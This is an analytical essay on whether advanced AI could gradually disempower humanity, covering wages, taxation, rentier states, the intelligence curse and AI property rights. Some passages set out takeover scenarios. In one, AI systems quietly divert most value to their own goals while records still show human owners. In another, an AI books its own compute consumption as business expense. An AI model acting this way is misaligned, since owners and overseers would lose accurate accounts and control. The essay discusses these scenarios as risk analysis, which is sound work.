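In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages but denies that humanity will therefore lose its economic power. When a company replaces its staff with AI, the money it saves goes to its shareholders, who are people. If the AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital, and humans own the capital.

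He thinks the conclusion survives even if AI systems earn wages. Companies can quickly produce more computing power, and therefore more AI workers, so competition among those workers could push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 percent and give the proceeds to people. He also doesn't see why competition would favour AI systems that own property, since a human owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still keep the money.

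In the two-rate model, a 5 percent tax on AI-directed output in year 30, shared among people, would raise human income from 163 to about 282 units but the human share only to 11 percent. Restoring most of that share would take a very large tax; a 50 percent tax, for example, would lift it to about 53 percent. These figures ignore the effect of earlier taxes on growth.

Davidson expects extreme concentration of power instead, because few people own much capital. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures on the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything. Income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and public stock ownership over 0.9. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, likewise expect full automation to bring ever-increasing inequality among human owners. The human share could then stay near 100 percent while most people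 had no more influence than in the last row of the table. Both outcomes could leave ordinary people with little influence, but taxing human owners is a different task from recovering control from AI systems.

Kulveit replied beneath the post that owning assets may not preserve control. Holding a steady stake in a radically changing economy is hard, and property rights depend on a state to enforce them. People may also receive income in name only. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the name of the king, who lacks the real say his medieval predecessors had in how to use it. Another participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that most Americans and Canadians then had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. One response was that these restrictions bind AI systems at least as tightly, so they move wealth from some humans to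 others without giving AI an advantage.

The most useful challenge was to the claim that AI systems on subsistence pay have no say over production. A critic asked whether the same reasoning would show that monkeys have nothing to fear from human economic growth. Davidson answered that nobody in the human economy works to supply monkeys, whereas an economy in which humans hold all the spare income would still serve humans. But he took seriously the suggestion that AI systems could make their own consumption hard to distinguish from business costs. For example, a system that manages a shipping company might order far more computing power than the ships need and record it as an expense. The system would own nothing and earn no wage, and the spending would not be taxed, but its preferences would still affect what the economy produced.

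### Davidson's strongest case for the other side

Davidson then tried to write the most convincing story in which everyone loses influence, including the rich. It has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting AI products for particular markets. The AI systems do not seek power, but their goals differ from those of the people they serve. Companies gain an advantage by deploying them anyway, and people come to believe whatever justifies this. Many decide that an AI may spend some resources on its own projects, or that events twenty years away are not their concern. They prefer assistants that play down the danger, and companies lose interest in selling truthful ones.

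Some careful people invest and keep a stake, but they are a shrinking minority. Eventually everyone who wants to compete, including them, has to deploy a superintelligent AI that passes on less than 1 percent of the value and diverts the rest to its own goals. A shareholder whose company makes 1,000 units in profit would get fewer than 10. The share register would still list only human owners, so official figures would put human ownership at 100 percent.

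The people in charge fail to stop this partly because they are numerous and distrust one another. A government that wanted to check a rival's AI would need its own AI to inspect the rival's training data and code, which the rival would refuse for fear of spying. The people in charge also have little selfish reason to act, because they will not die. They will lose the chance to use the universe's resources for anything humans value. Comfort therefore contributes to the loss of power by making resistance less urgent.

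This version shares parts of the 2019 account, since the AI systems serve their owners badly and reassuring advice helps hide it. But people's comfort could still be real, because 1 percent of a vast economy can buy a great deal.

Davidson found the story coherent but thought changes this large unlikely. He noted that culture often changes radically because older generations die, which he did not expect to happen here. In notes he called very rough, he guessed that if researchers solve technical alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. One of the 2025 paper's co-authors objected in the comments that solving alignment may not help if the safer systems perform worse, because competitors would not use them.

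### What happens to wages and the labour share

In the objection, Davidson grants that people will stop earning wages. Recent economic models suggest that wages could survive full automation and even rise, while becoming a tiny share of total income. The most detailed treatment is Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do any kind of work with enough computing power (compute) and that compute grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, in which workers and owners of compute are paid what they add to output.

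He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. Output cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, so AI eventually does all of it, sometimes alongside people. Humans may keep some supplementary work to themselves. From then on, a worker is worth at most the compute that she saves. If replicating an accountant's year takes compute that could otherwise produce 80,000 dollars of output, she earns up to 80,000 dollars, however large the economy becomes. When all work is bottleneck work, the formula is simple:

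output = *A* × (compute + the compute needed to replicate all human work)

Here *A* is the output from one unit of compute. The last term stays fixed while compute grows, so the labour share falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion people would perform at most 10²⁸ operations per second.

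Even so, he proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small group of workers moved into a zone without AI, they would produce what they did before. A competitive economy already uses its workers as productively as it can, so the move could not raise total output. The workers must therefore add at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it, and their wages equal what they add.

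This guarantee covers the total, not each worker. Someone whose pay was high because her last remaining task couldn't be automated loses that premium once it can be. The proof also requires labour and compute to be the only scarce resources. If land or energy were scarce too, the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks the possible harm is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and partly because wages and land income combined would still rise. That combined rise may not help a worker who rents, since she has no income from land.

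When AI also does scientific research, Restrepo's equations can reproduce the two growth rates. Better technology raises the value of both human work and compute, but only compute also grows in quantity. If technology improves 2 percent a year and compute grows 18 percent, total wages rise 2 percent a year and income from compute rises about 20 percent. If labour starts with 90 percent of income and compute with 10 percent, labour would receive about 6 percent after thirty years. But people own the compute in his model, so the human share does not have to fall with the labour share.

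Korinek is less hopeful about wages in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). He treats machines as perfect substitutes for workers and expects the value of labour to fall as machines accumulate, while output grows faster. His disagreement with Restrepo depends on whether compute keeps its value as it becomes abundant. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute settles at a positive level, which supports wages.

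While production still needs workers, pay can rise even as the labour share falls. If output grows from 100 to 150 and the labour share drops from 60 to 50 percent, total pay rises from 60 to 75. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the labour share is above its wage-maximising level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise wages there. They attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the outcome depends on how easily AI replaces workers. AI lowers the labour share once substitutability exceeds 1 on the paper's scale, but lowers wages only above about 3. Between those values, wages rise while the labour share falls. Neither result shows what happens once AI can do everything.

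Near full automation, average pay can be a misleading guide to total labour income. Edhan and Hellman find that this total can shrink because fewer jobs need people, while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. If 100 jobs that each pay 1 unit become 10 jobs that each pay 2 units, the average wage doubles but total pay falls by 80 percent.

The labour share might also stay above zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model by assuming that physical tasks take far more compute to automate than mental ones. People could then keep essential physical jobs for a long time, or indefinitely if total compute has a limit. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, points to goods that people value partly because a human provides them, such as a live concert. If people spent a large enough part of their growing wealth on such goods, wages would keep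 pace. That would protect workers from the owners of machines, but not from AI systems that don't value human-provided goods.

### Sharing the income from capital

Growiec and colleagues expect physical capital, such as chips and robots, to receive almost all income in the long run. AI software can spread to all available hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input. A tax on AI services would therefore eventually raise almost nothing, and policies would have to target the ownership of physical capital or the income from it.

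A basic income funded by taxes on capital could rise with capital income, but capital owners would have a reason to lobby for slower increases. Under universal basic capital, everyone would hold a right to part of the income from capital, which they could not sell, and payments would grow with the capital stock. The choice affects welfare and power differently. A basic income that grew 2 percent a year could keep everyone comfortable while the recipients' share of a fast-growing economy shrank towards zero. A fixed stake in all capital would preserve their share of income, as long as AI systems did not own a growing part of that capital.

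Davidson suggests a version in which people would depend less on political decisions because the state would not need to redistribute every year. The government would use AI taxes to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. It would still have to enforce these rules and protect the investments. Kulveit and colleagues see a general problem with such remedies. A state that becomes the main distributor of AI wealth gains economic leverage over its citizens just as it stops needing their taxes.

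## Why a government might provide for citizens it no longer needs

If people live on a share of AI income, the state will probably have to collect and distribute it. Whether it keeps paying depends on its reasons for looking after people. So far, one strong reason has been its need for them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made states more responsive. A state that wanted a skilled workforce had reason to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, such needs led even autocratic governments to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies after two generations.

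This need gives people leverage beyond the vote. The essay *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* proposes a rule that a group has a say in politics if its members can coordinate and can either fight or stop essential work. Medieval peasants grew the food, but they were too poor, scattered and illiterate to act together. Soviet citizens could read and did essential work, but surveillance and censorship kept them from organising. The rule is rough, since priests have often held power without fighting or doing such work. But it shows that AI could weaken people both by doing the essential work and by making it harder for them to coordinate.

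### Taxes

A ruler who cares only about revenue will build a school that costs 100 units if its pupils will later pay 150 units more in tax than they would have without it. If AI does the work they would have done, and the extra tax falls to 5 units, only a ruler with some other reason to educate children will build the school. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), applies this reasoning to roads, courts and welfare. Drago and Laine accept the objection that parents will always want human teachers, but see no reason for the state to pay those teachers.

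People would still pay sales taxes, but mostly with money the state had given them. If a government pays a woman 100 units and collects 20 when she spends them, the payment costs it 80. A government loses revenue when a worker becomes too ill to work, but it would save money by cutting this woman's payment.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They expect AI to move other countries towards such figures. But although Norway and the Congo have similar shares, Norway has one of the highest living standards in the world, while an estimated 73.5 percent of Congolese people lived on less than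 2.15 dollars a day in 2024. The revenue share shows how far a state can do without its taxpayers, but does not predict how it will treat them.

### Soldiers, police and officials

A government cannot do too much harm to the communities its soldiers come from, because the army might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders, so a commander who wants a hundred soldiers to fire on a crowd needs most of them to go along. With autonomous weapons, the commander might need the cooperation of only the few people who control the software.

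Officials have similar discretion. A clerk who handles evictions can warn a family, lose a file or read a rule generously. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to prefer AI systems partly because they would not take bribes, build a power base or object on principle. A government that replaced its clerks to stop corruption would also lose any who might have refused to carry out a cruel policy.

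Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier. A coup would need fewer people to cooperate, but rules written into software could bind commanders more tightly than custom does. Either way, ordinary recruits would have less influence over what the army does.

### Protest and strikes

Protests put pressure on a government by disrupting daily life and by raising the possibility that the police will refuse to clear the streets. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it has any effect. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes a scenario in which an AI analyst is assigned to every citizen, so that people could be educated and in constant contact but unable to organise in secret. The same surveillance could reduce crime, so people might be safer than before while being less able to protest.

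Whether strikes still work depends on which jobs people keep. The essay considers a hopeful forecast in which AI takes over the production of commodities and people move into care, teaching, hospitality and crafts, where customers value having a person do the work. Employment could stay full, and the new jobs might be better paid. But in the essay's example, nothing would happen if every podcaster in the world went on strike. The forecast also includes nurses and childcare workers, who would surely have more leverage, at least over the families that rely on them.

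Rich countries have already moved most of their workers into services without becoming authoritarian, which seems to count against this argument. The essay replies that services make up about 80 percent of the French economy, but workers in the rest can still bring the country to a halt, and everyone else benefits from their leverage. The essay admits that this explanation is hard to test because it predicts no political change until machines replace the last essential workers. If it is right, the survival of democracy through earlier waves of automation is weak evidence about what would happen after those workers are replaced.

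People could keep the vote throughout. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue while politicians rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and explain what existing laws mean. A government that cancels an election today risks strikes, mass refusal to pay taxes and mutiny. If those risks disappeared, elections would depend more on habit and the goodwill of people in office.

A government might keep providing for its citizens out of habit. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* names institutional inertia as the most likely reason its forecast could fail, and gives retired people as an example. Few of them work, yet the essay describes them as the strongest political force throughout the West, because the people who work or carry weapons prefer stability. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state still needs, many of whom are their children and hope to draw pensions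 themselves. If the state needed nobody, pensioners would have no such allies.

### How redistribution shifts the burden

A basic income would solve the most urgent problem, that people without wages cannot buy food. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the state would then be making up for an economy that no longer served people, so their welfare would depend on the state continuing to serve them.

A worker might pay a third of her wages in tax. The state needs her money, and if it cancels her child benefit, she can still pay the rent. After full automation, the state no longer depends on her, and she lives on a monthly payment from it. An official could delay the payments to a rebellious city or withhold them from anyone arrested at a demonstration, so she would have to think about her rent before attending one, even if her income had doubled.

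Efforts to protect one part of society can also shift the burden to another. A government might protect people from manipulative AI media by regulating what they see, but this would give officials more control over how citizens understand the world. Giving voters more direct power over the government could help keep it honest, but anyone who manipulated public opinion would then gain more influence over the state.

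The blog post *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* points out that debates about basic income concern how people without jobs will get money, not how they will have power. It suggests asking whether people should keep certain jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure to preserve humanity's influence, even if AI could do them better. This would preserve some leverage, but a country that reserved many such jobs would be at a disadvantage against rivals that did them better.

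### States that already live on oil

Some governments already need little tax from their people. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain, Libya and the United Arab Emirates have each at times received more than half of their revenue from oil. Political scientists call such countries rentier states because they live on rents, or income from owning something scarce. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory in *The Rentier State* (1987).

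*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) summarises the ideas of Beblawi and Luciani. For Beblawi, a rentier state's income comes from foreigners and goes directly to the government. Only a few people help to produce it, while the majority only distribute or use it. Luciani argued that a government with enough oil money taxes people lightly or not at all, which makes them less likely to demand a say in how it governs. The idea draws on the history of England and France, where demands for representation grew out of rulers' attempts to raise taxes. John Waterbury was not convinced, because heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

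The theory does little to predict whether people in such states live well. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than 8,000 dollars of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor when the autocrats who ruled them in those years took power. In Oman, public services expanded quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, most people stayed in abject poverty, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

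*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses rentier states to argue for taxing AI early. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's mortality figures. Oman is better evidence that a government can provide for people who have little say in how they are governed.

Eibl and Hertog think rulers of oil-rich countries want above all to stay in power, and spend on welfare according to the threats they see. Where rulers see little threat, Eibl and Hertog expect a small elite to keep the money. If they are right, citizens' comfort in a rentier state still depends partly on their leverage, because the ruler is buying off people who could cause trouble.

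### What the oil evidence supports

Ross tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's political system from 0 to 10 (most democratic) and measured its fuel exports as a share of GDP. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the year and the country's score five years earlier. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45 percent of GDP, lost 1.5 points because of its oil.

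The effect was largest in poor countries. Ross considered a country of twenty million people that starts exporting 10 billion dollars of oil a year. Its democracy score falls by 0.93 points over five years if income per person was 800 dollars before the discovery, and by 0.16 if it was 8,000 dollars. Other mineral exports were also associated with less democracy, but exports of food and other farm products were not. This fits Beblawi's definition, since farming employs many people and its income mostly bypasses the state.

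Ross found some support for Luciani's tax mechanism. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes became more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. But the effect of higher taxes faded within two or three years. Ross's measure also combined taxes on citizens with taxes on company profits. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would score high on it, so his test cannot show whether such a government would still listen to its people.

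Ross reports a more serious problem in a footnote. When he used a method that compares each country only with its own past, the oil effect was no longer statistically significant. Oil countries might therefore be less democratic because of something that predates the oil, such as their colonial history.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their challenge on this possibility. Using data going back to 1800, they followed individual countries over time and found no systematic tendency for oil and other resources to hold back democracy. They judged that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on resources had benefited politically or seen no effect, and that 8 might have suffered.

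In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and agreed about the period before the 1970s. No country produced even 100 dollars of oil per person a year before 1918, and until the late 1960s a handful of Western companies took most of the profits from oil outside the West. In the 1970s, governments seized oil companies' assets or forced better contracts on them. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without substantial oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often, or five times as often if only countries with at least 500 dollars of oil per person are counted as producers. Andersen and Ross also found the effect after 1980 when they compared countries with their own past.

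They also criticised the count of 53 countries for lacking a comparison group, without which it could not show whether oil helped or hindered democracy. The oil countries became slightly more democratic, but the others made much more progress.

The effect is not universal. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. Ross's later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), argues that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is a narrower claim than that it destroys democracy. His 2001 paper had noted that large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about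 citizens of existing autocracies than about citizens of old, rich democracies.

### Where the comparison with oil fails

An AI-funded state would differ from an oil state in several ways, and most of them would leave people with less leverage.

| | Oil state | State that lives on AI income |
|---|---|---|
| **Producing the income** | Needs some workers to extract and move the oil | Might eventually need almost none |
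| **Keeping order** | Needs loyal soldiers and police | Could use AI surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| **Running the government** | Needs human officials | Could automate most of their work |
| **The future** | Oil can run out, so the ruler has a reason to develop other industries and their workers | AI keeps improving, so this reason disappears |
| **Collecting the income** | Since the 1970s, governments have captured much of it | Much of it may go to private companies, often abroad |

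Gulf rulers provide for their citizens while still needing soldiers, officials and public order. Their example shows that people can live well without the leverage that comes from paying taxes. It doesn't show what would happen if they lost their other leverage too, because no country has yet been able to do without its people.

The last row points the other way, because many governments might never become rentiers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) distinguishes robots, which a country can tax within its borders, from AI services, whose profits a foreign company can book in the country of its choice. A country that used foreign AI might then resemble the oil producers of the 1950s, whose resources mostly enriched foreign firms. Andersen and Ross find that oil changed those countries' politics little. Their governments could still tax workers, but a government whose people no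 longer earned wages might want to provide for them and lack the money. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union and finds that automation strains public budgets, even without an expansion of public services, if foreigners own all the capital it adds. The rentier comparison therefore best fits the few countries whose governments can tax or own the leading AI companies.

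### The intelligence curse: a human elite keeps the power

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, even politicians may eventually have little control over what the state does. Drago and Laine also describe ordinary people losing power, but they expect other humans to hold it, at least for a while. Under what they call the intelligence curse, large organisations that acquire general-purpose AI lose their incentive to invest in people, much as oil-rich governments do. AI companies become rentiers, because every other business must pay them for the systems that replace its workers. Energy companies and landlords prosper, while café chains fade because their customers have no income. Companies increasingly produce for one another and for the goals of their owners.

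Drago and Laine also explain why this elite might be permanent. Today, an investor with a billion dollars has to find and recruit talented people, who are rare, hard to recognise and often care more about their own projects than about money. Newcomers with ability but no wealth can therefore beat established firms. If AI can do the work of the best researchers, anyone who can pay for the computers can have as many copies as they want. Wealth then buys results directly, and talent without wealth is worth little. A family's standing in the distant future might depend, for example, on whether an ancestor worked at OpenAI.

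They describe several versions of this future, which differ greatly in how well people live. In the best, the world resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but people without capital cannot affect anything beyond their own social circle. In a worse one, trillionaires hold almost unlimited power over a permanent lower class. In the worst, humanity dies out as competition gradually favours AI power over human prosperity. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* argues that the rulers would be unlikely to last long, because their own AI systems would eventually replace them.

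Drago and Laine's case that ordinary people would lose power is stronger than their case that they would become poor. They expect states to cut public spending because it would no longer bring a return, and because a state that paid a basic income could fall behind its rivals. How far it would fall behind depends on what the payments cost relative to the economy. Drago and Laine also imagine wealthy people spending their fortunes on colonising Mars or on pleasure, which need not bring a return either. Anyone who could pay for a city on Mars could also pay to feed many people on Earth. Without the old incentives, people's comfort depends on what the powerful happen to value and on any laws that still bind them.

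Drago and Laine describe two ways countries have escaped the resource curse. One is to develop industries that need people, which for AI would mean building tools that make workers more useful instead of replacing them. The other is to have strong institutions before the money arrives. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. When Norway found its oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and a critical press. Its oil fund is now worth over 300,000 dollars per citizen. But Norway still gets about 70 percent of its state revenue from other sources, so its institutions have never had to protect people whom the state could do without.

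## Whether people without power could stay comfortable

A country with honest institutions might keep paying its citizens a good income for years after it stopped needing them. Writers on AI risk disagree about how long that could last. Some see comfort without power as a stage on the way to destitution or extinction. Others think humanity will probably end up in that condition permanently.

### How comfort could run out

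Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that past societies could treat people only so badly. Governments have seized property and ideologies have led to genocide, but every such system needed people to run it, and one that failed to meet their basic needs eventually collapsed. Similarly, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems can run the farms, armies and media, and also spread ideologies, a society could survive without meeting the basic needs of anyone who lives in it.

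In some accounts of gradual AI failure, markets would cause part of the harm. AI systems would compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities could become more expensive while the economy produced more of almost everything else. Companies might also stop making things that use many resources and serve only people. A factory that makes tractor parts might close because a chip plant can pay more for the steel, and farms would have to manage without the parts. Products that take mostly thought to make would stay cheap. People might struggle to pay for food and housing while enjoying mood-lifting drugs and virtual worlds full of AI characters.

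Kulveit and colleagues also cite two bleaker forecasts. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider a return to Malthusian conditions, in which a population grows until it has little beyond bare subsistence. AI systems can multiply far faster than people, and competition from them could put necessities out of people's reach if people are too weak to defend their property. The researcher Andrew Critch sees a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out through pollution, exhausted resources or war. He expects most of this risk to fall between 2030 and 2040. The figure is his personal judgment, not the result of a model.

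Some writers doubt that humans would survive for long after losing control, even if every AI system obeyed its owner. They argue that competition would still push owners to stop supervising their systems, until nobody was directing resources towards human needs. Recovery could become impossible well before people came to physical harm, and people could live comfortably in between. The same writers suggest that people might gain no more from rivalry between AI systems than monkeys gain from rivalry between human governments. But monkeys do survive where humans want them to and can spare some forest, which suggests that a powerless species can last if the powerful are willing and have enough resources.

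### What a shrinking share buys

Rising prices could make people poorer even if nobody wished them harm or broke a law. In the calculation with two growth rates, human income grows 2 percent a year and AI-directed output 20 percent, so the human share falls from 90 to about 6 percent in thirty years. The calculation assumes that a unit of income keeps its buying power. That is cautious for clothes or software, which AI would probably make cheaper, but a poor assumption for land and energy, which could become more expensive. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that abundance will still be finite, and that there will be prices where many parties trade.

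Suppose the supply of land and energy stays fixed, and people and AI systems each spend a constant fraction of their income on it. If that fraction is the same for both, the price rises in proportion to total spending, and:

land and energy people can afford, relative to year 0 = growth in human income ÷ growth in total spending

After thirty years, human income has grown 1.81-fold and total spending 25.4-fold, so people can afford about 7 percent of the land and energy they once bought.

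| Year | Human income (year 0 = 1) | Price of land and energy (year 0 = 1) | Land and energy people can afford | Efficiency gain needed to offset the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 100% | none |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.7 | 71% | 1.4 times |
| 20 | 1.49 | 5.2 | 29% | 3.5 times |
| 30 | 1.81 | 25.4 | 7% | 14 times |

A household might start with an income of 100 and spend 30 of it on land and energy, through its rent, heating and food. If its income is 181 thirty years later and it still spends 30 percent on land and energy, it gets about 2 units of them instead of 30. If manufactured goods have become 90 percent cheaper, the rest of its income buys 18 times as many of them as before. Even if the household spent its whole income on land and energy, it could afford only 7 units, less than a quarter of what it used to have.

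To live as well as before, people would need to get 14 times as much food, warmth and floor space from each unit of land and energy. That requires an average improvement of about 9 percent a year, but the required rate rises from below 2 percent to more than 16 percent by the thirtieth year, because the AI part of the economy increasingly sets the price. If the two growth rates continued, efficiency would have to double roughly every four years. Taller buildings and better heating could deliver some of this, but a human body uses about 100 watts however advanced the economy is, so efficiency could not keep improving indefinitely. If AI quadrupled the supply of land and energy, a 3.5-fold gain in efficiency would be enough.

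The result depends on who owns the land. A woman who owns her house and a field does not have to outbid anyone to stay, and she would be rich if she sold. Human income would then grow faster than 2 percent, so the calculation mainly describes tenants and people who live on slowly growing payments. Owners could still lose their land through taxes based on its market value. They could also sell it at prices that made each sale sensible, leaving their children to rent. The squeeze would be milder if AI systems spent a smaller fraction of their income on the resources people need, for example by building data centres in deserts or in orbit.

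### What people would live on

Wages offer little protection. Economists often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The principle works because the better party has limited time. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Jan Kulveit points out that an AI system can start another copy of itself, so the only relevant cost is that of running the copy. He thinks the principle could hold while human pay fell to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, which would be a tenth of a cent an hour if the minimum were 10 dollars. Employers might then hire nobody, because dealing with a slow human would cost more than the work was worth. Restrepo's model of an automated economy gives a more hopeful guarantee about total wages, but it assumes that land and energy are not scarce.

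People would therefore depend on what they own or what others give them. The arguments that comfort can last are reasons to expect AI systems to respect human property or to be generous.

### Minimal care

Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, argues that humanity will probably lose almost all its power and still live very well. He assumes that the AI systems in charge are far more capable than any human and care about humanity at least slightly. He compares this slight care to how people would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not let it die out or suffer if protecting it took few resources and posed no risk. AI systems might acquire such care from training on human writing, or from partly successful attempts to give them good values.

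Nesov's argument also depends on AI systems having no use for people. Animals suffer on factory farms because people want something from them. A superintelligence could make anything it wanted without human help, so it would have no industry that harmed people as a by-product. Keeping people comfortable would take little beyond the matter and energy set aside for humanity, because arranging a good life within that allowance takes mainly knowledge, which a superintelligence would have in plenty. The AI systems must also keep caring about people, and Nesov expects sufficiently competent ones to prevent their own values, and those of their successors, from drifting.

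In the discussion beneath the essay, he gave rough odds of 20 percent that humanity goes extinct, 2 percent that it obtains a significant part of the universe's resources, and perhaps 1 percent that human life is seriously warped against people's considered wishes. That leaves about 77 percent for comfort without power.

But the people who enjoy this comfort might not be anyone now alive. Nesov uses "the future of humanity" to mean the future of all minds that descend from present civilisation, which might eventually include few biological humans or none. He accepts that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He also expects people to be unable to do any harm, and suggests this could be ensured by denying them direct access to the physical world. Even someone who accepts all his premises should therefore put her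 chance of living comfortably in her own house and body below 77 percent.

### The billionaire's 77 dollars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues against the idea that powerful AI systems would provide for people simply because doing so would take few of their resources. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he imagines AI systems surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap to light the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's 170 billion dollars is 77 dollars, and Arnault does not send strangers that amount just because he can afford to.

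Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence could keep people alive. He calculates that sustaining every living human body would take 800 billion watts, a small part of the sunlight reaching Earth. But he argues that the AI would have to want to do it. Nesov agrees that his own argument fails unless the AI cares at least minimally about people, so they disagree about whether training will produce that care. Yudkowsky thinks no clever machine-learning technique will.

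The comparison also shows how little care would be enough. At 77 dollars each, Arnault could pay for about 2.2 billion things, so humanity would have to be among the 2.2 billion things an AI most wanted. This would be very unlikely for a mind chosen at random, because there are far more things it could want. It seems less unlikely for a mind that learned from human writing, which is mostly about people. But a mind can know a lot about people without caring about them, and Nesov's critics pointed out that humans know a great deal about the species and peoples they have destroyed.

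A small loss can also outweigh an AI's slight care for humans. Nesov mentions that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, and that the expansion of the universe removes about one from reach every few years. If "few" means three, an AI that held back for thirty years to avoid disrupting life on Earth would lose ten galaxies, or 2.5 parts in a billion. An AI willing to give up one part in a billion for humanity would leave Earth its sunlight but would not accept the delay. It might instead scan everyone's brain and take the planet apart, which is one of the options Nesov describes that would use few resources.

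One commenter called comfort without power a very fragile equilibrium, since slightly less care would mean extinction and slightly more would mean sharing power. The range is wider than this suggests. An AI that gave humanity a billionth of its resources and one that gave a thousandth, a million times as much, would both keep people comfortable without giving them much say. The greater risk is that the AI does not care at all, or that its care is directed at something other than the lives people want. Another commenter observed that beneficiaries do not choose what they receive. Jeff Bezos paid to recover Apollo rocket engines from the sea floor and gave them to a museum, which benefits the public but does not help someone who needs 77 dollars.

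### Property rights for people who produce nothing

AI systems that didn't care about people might still leave people's property alone. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans and AI systems are now in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that small, repeated trades become worth more than conflict. Their proposal assumes that AI systems would want to buy human labour, so it would work less well as that labour lost its value.

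*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, argues for giving AI systems these rights without assuming that people have anything to sell. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He notes that the private and state property in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars, and that the other forty-nine states could amend the constitution, take it all and win any war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that every other owner would fear being next and stop investing. He argues that AI systems with savings would have the same reason to leave human property alone.

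In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan objected that AI systems could rob only those who are not useful. Humans, who produce nothing, would lose their property, while every working AI would stay secure. Assadi replied that today's useful AI will be obsolete one day too. For example, an AI might manage warehouses for decades, save its wages and then face much better rivals. Once it stopped working, a rule that the useless may keep nothing would apply to it as well. It therefore has reason to defend human pensioners, as long as it expects AI to keep improving and cannot count on upgrades to stay competitive.

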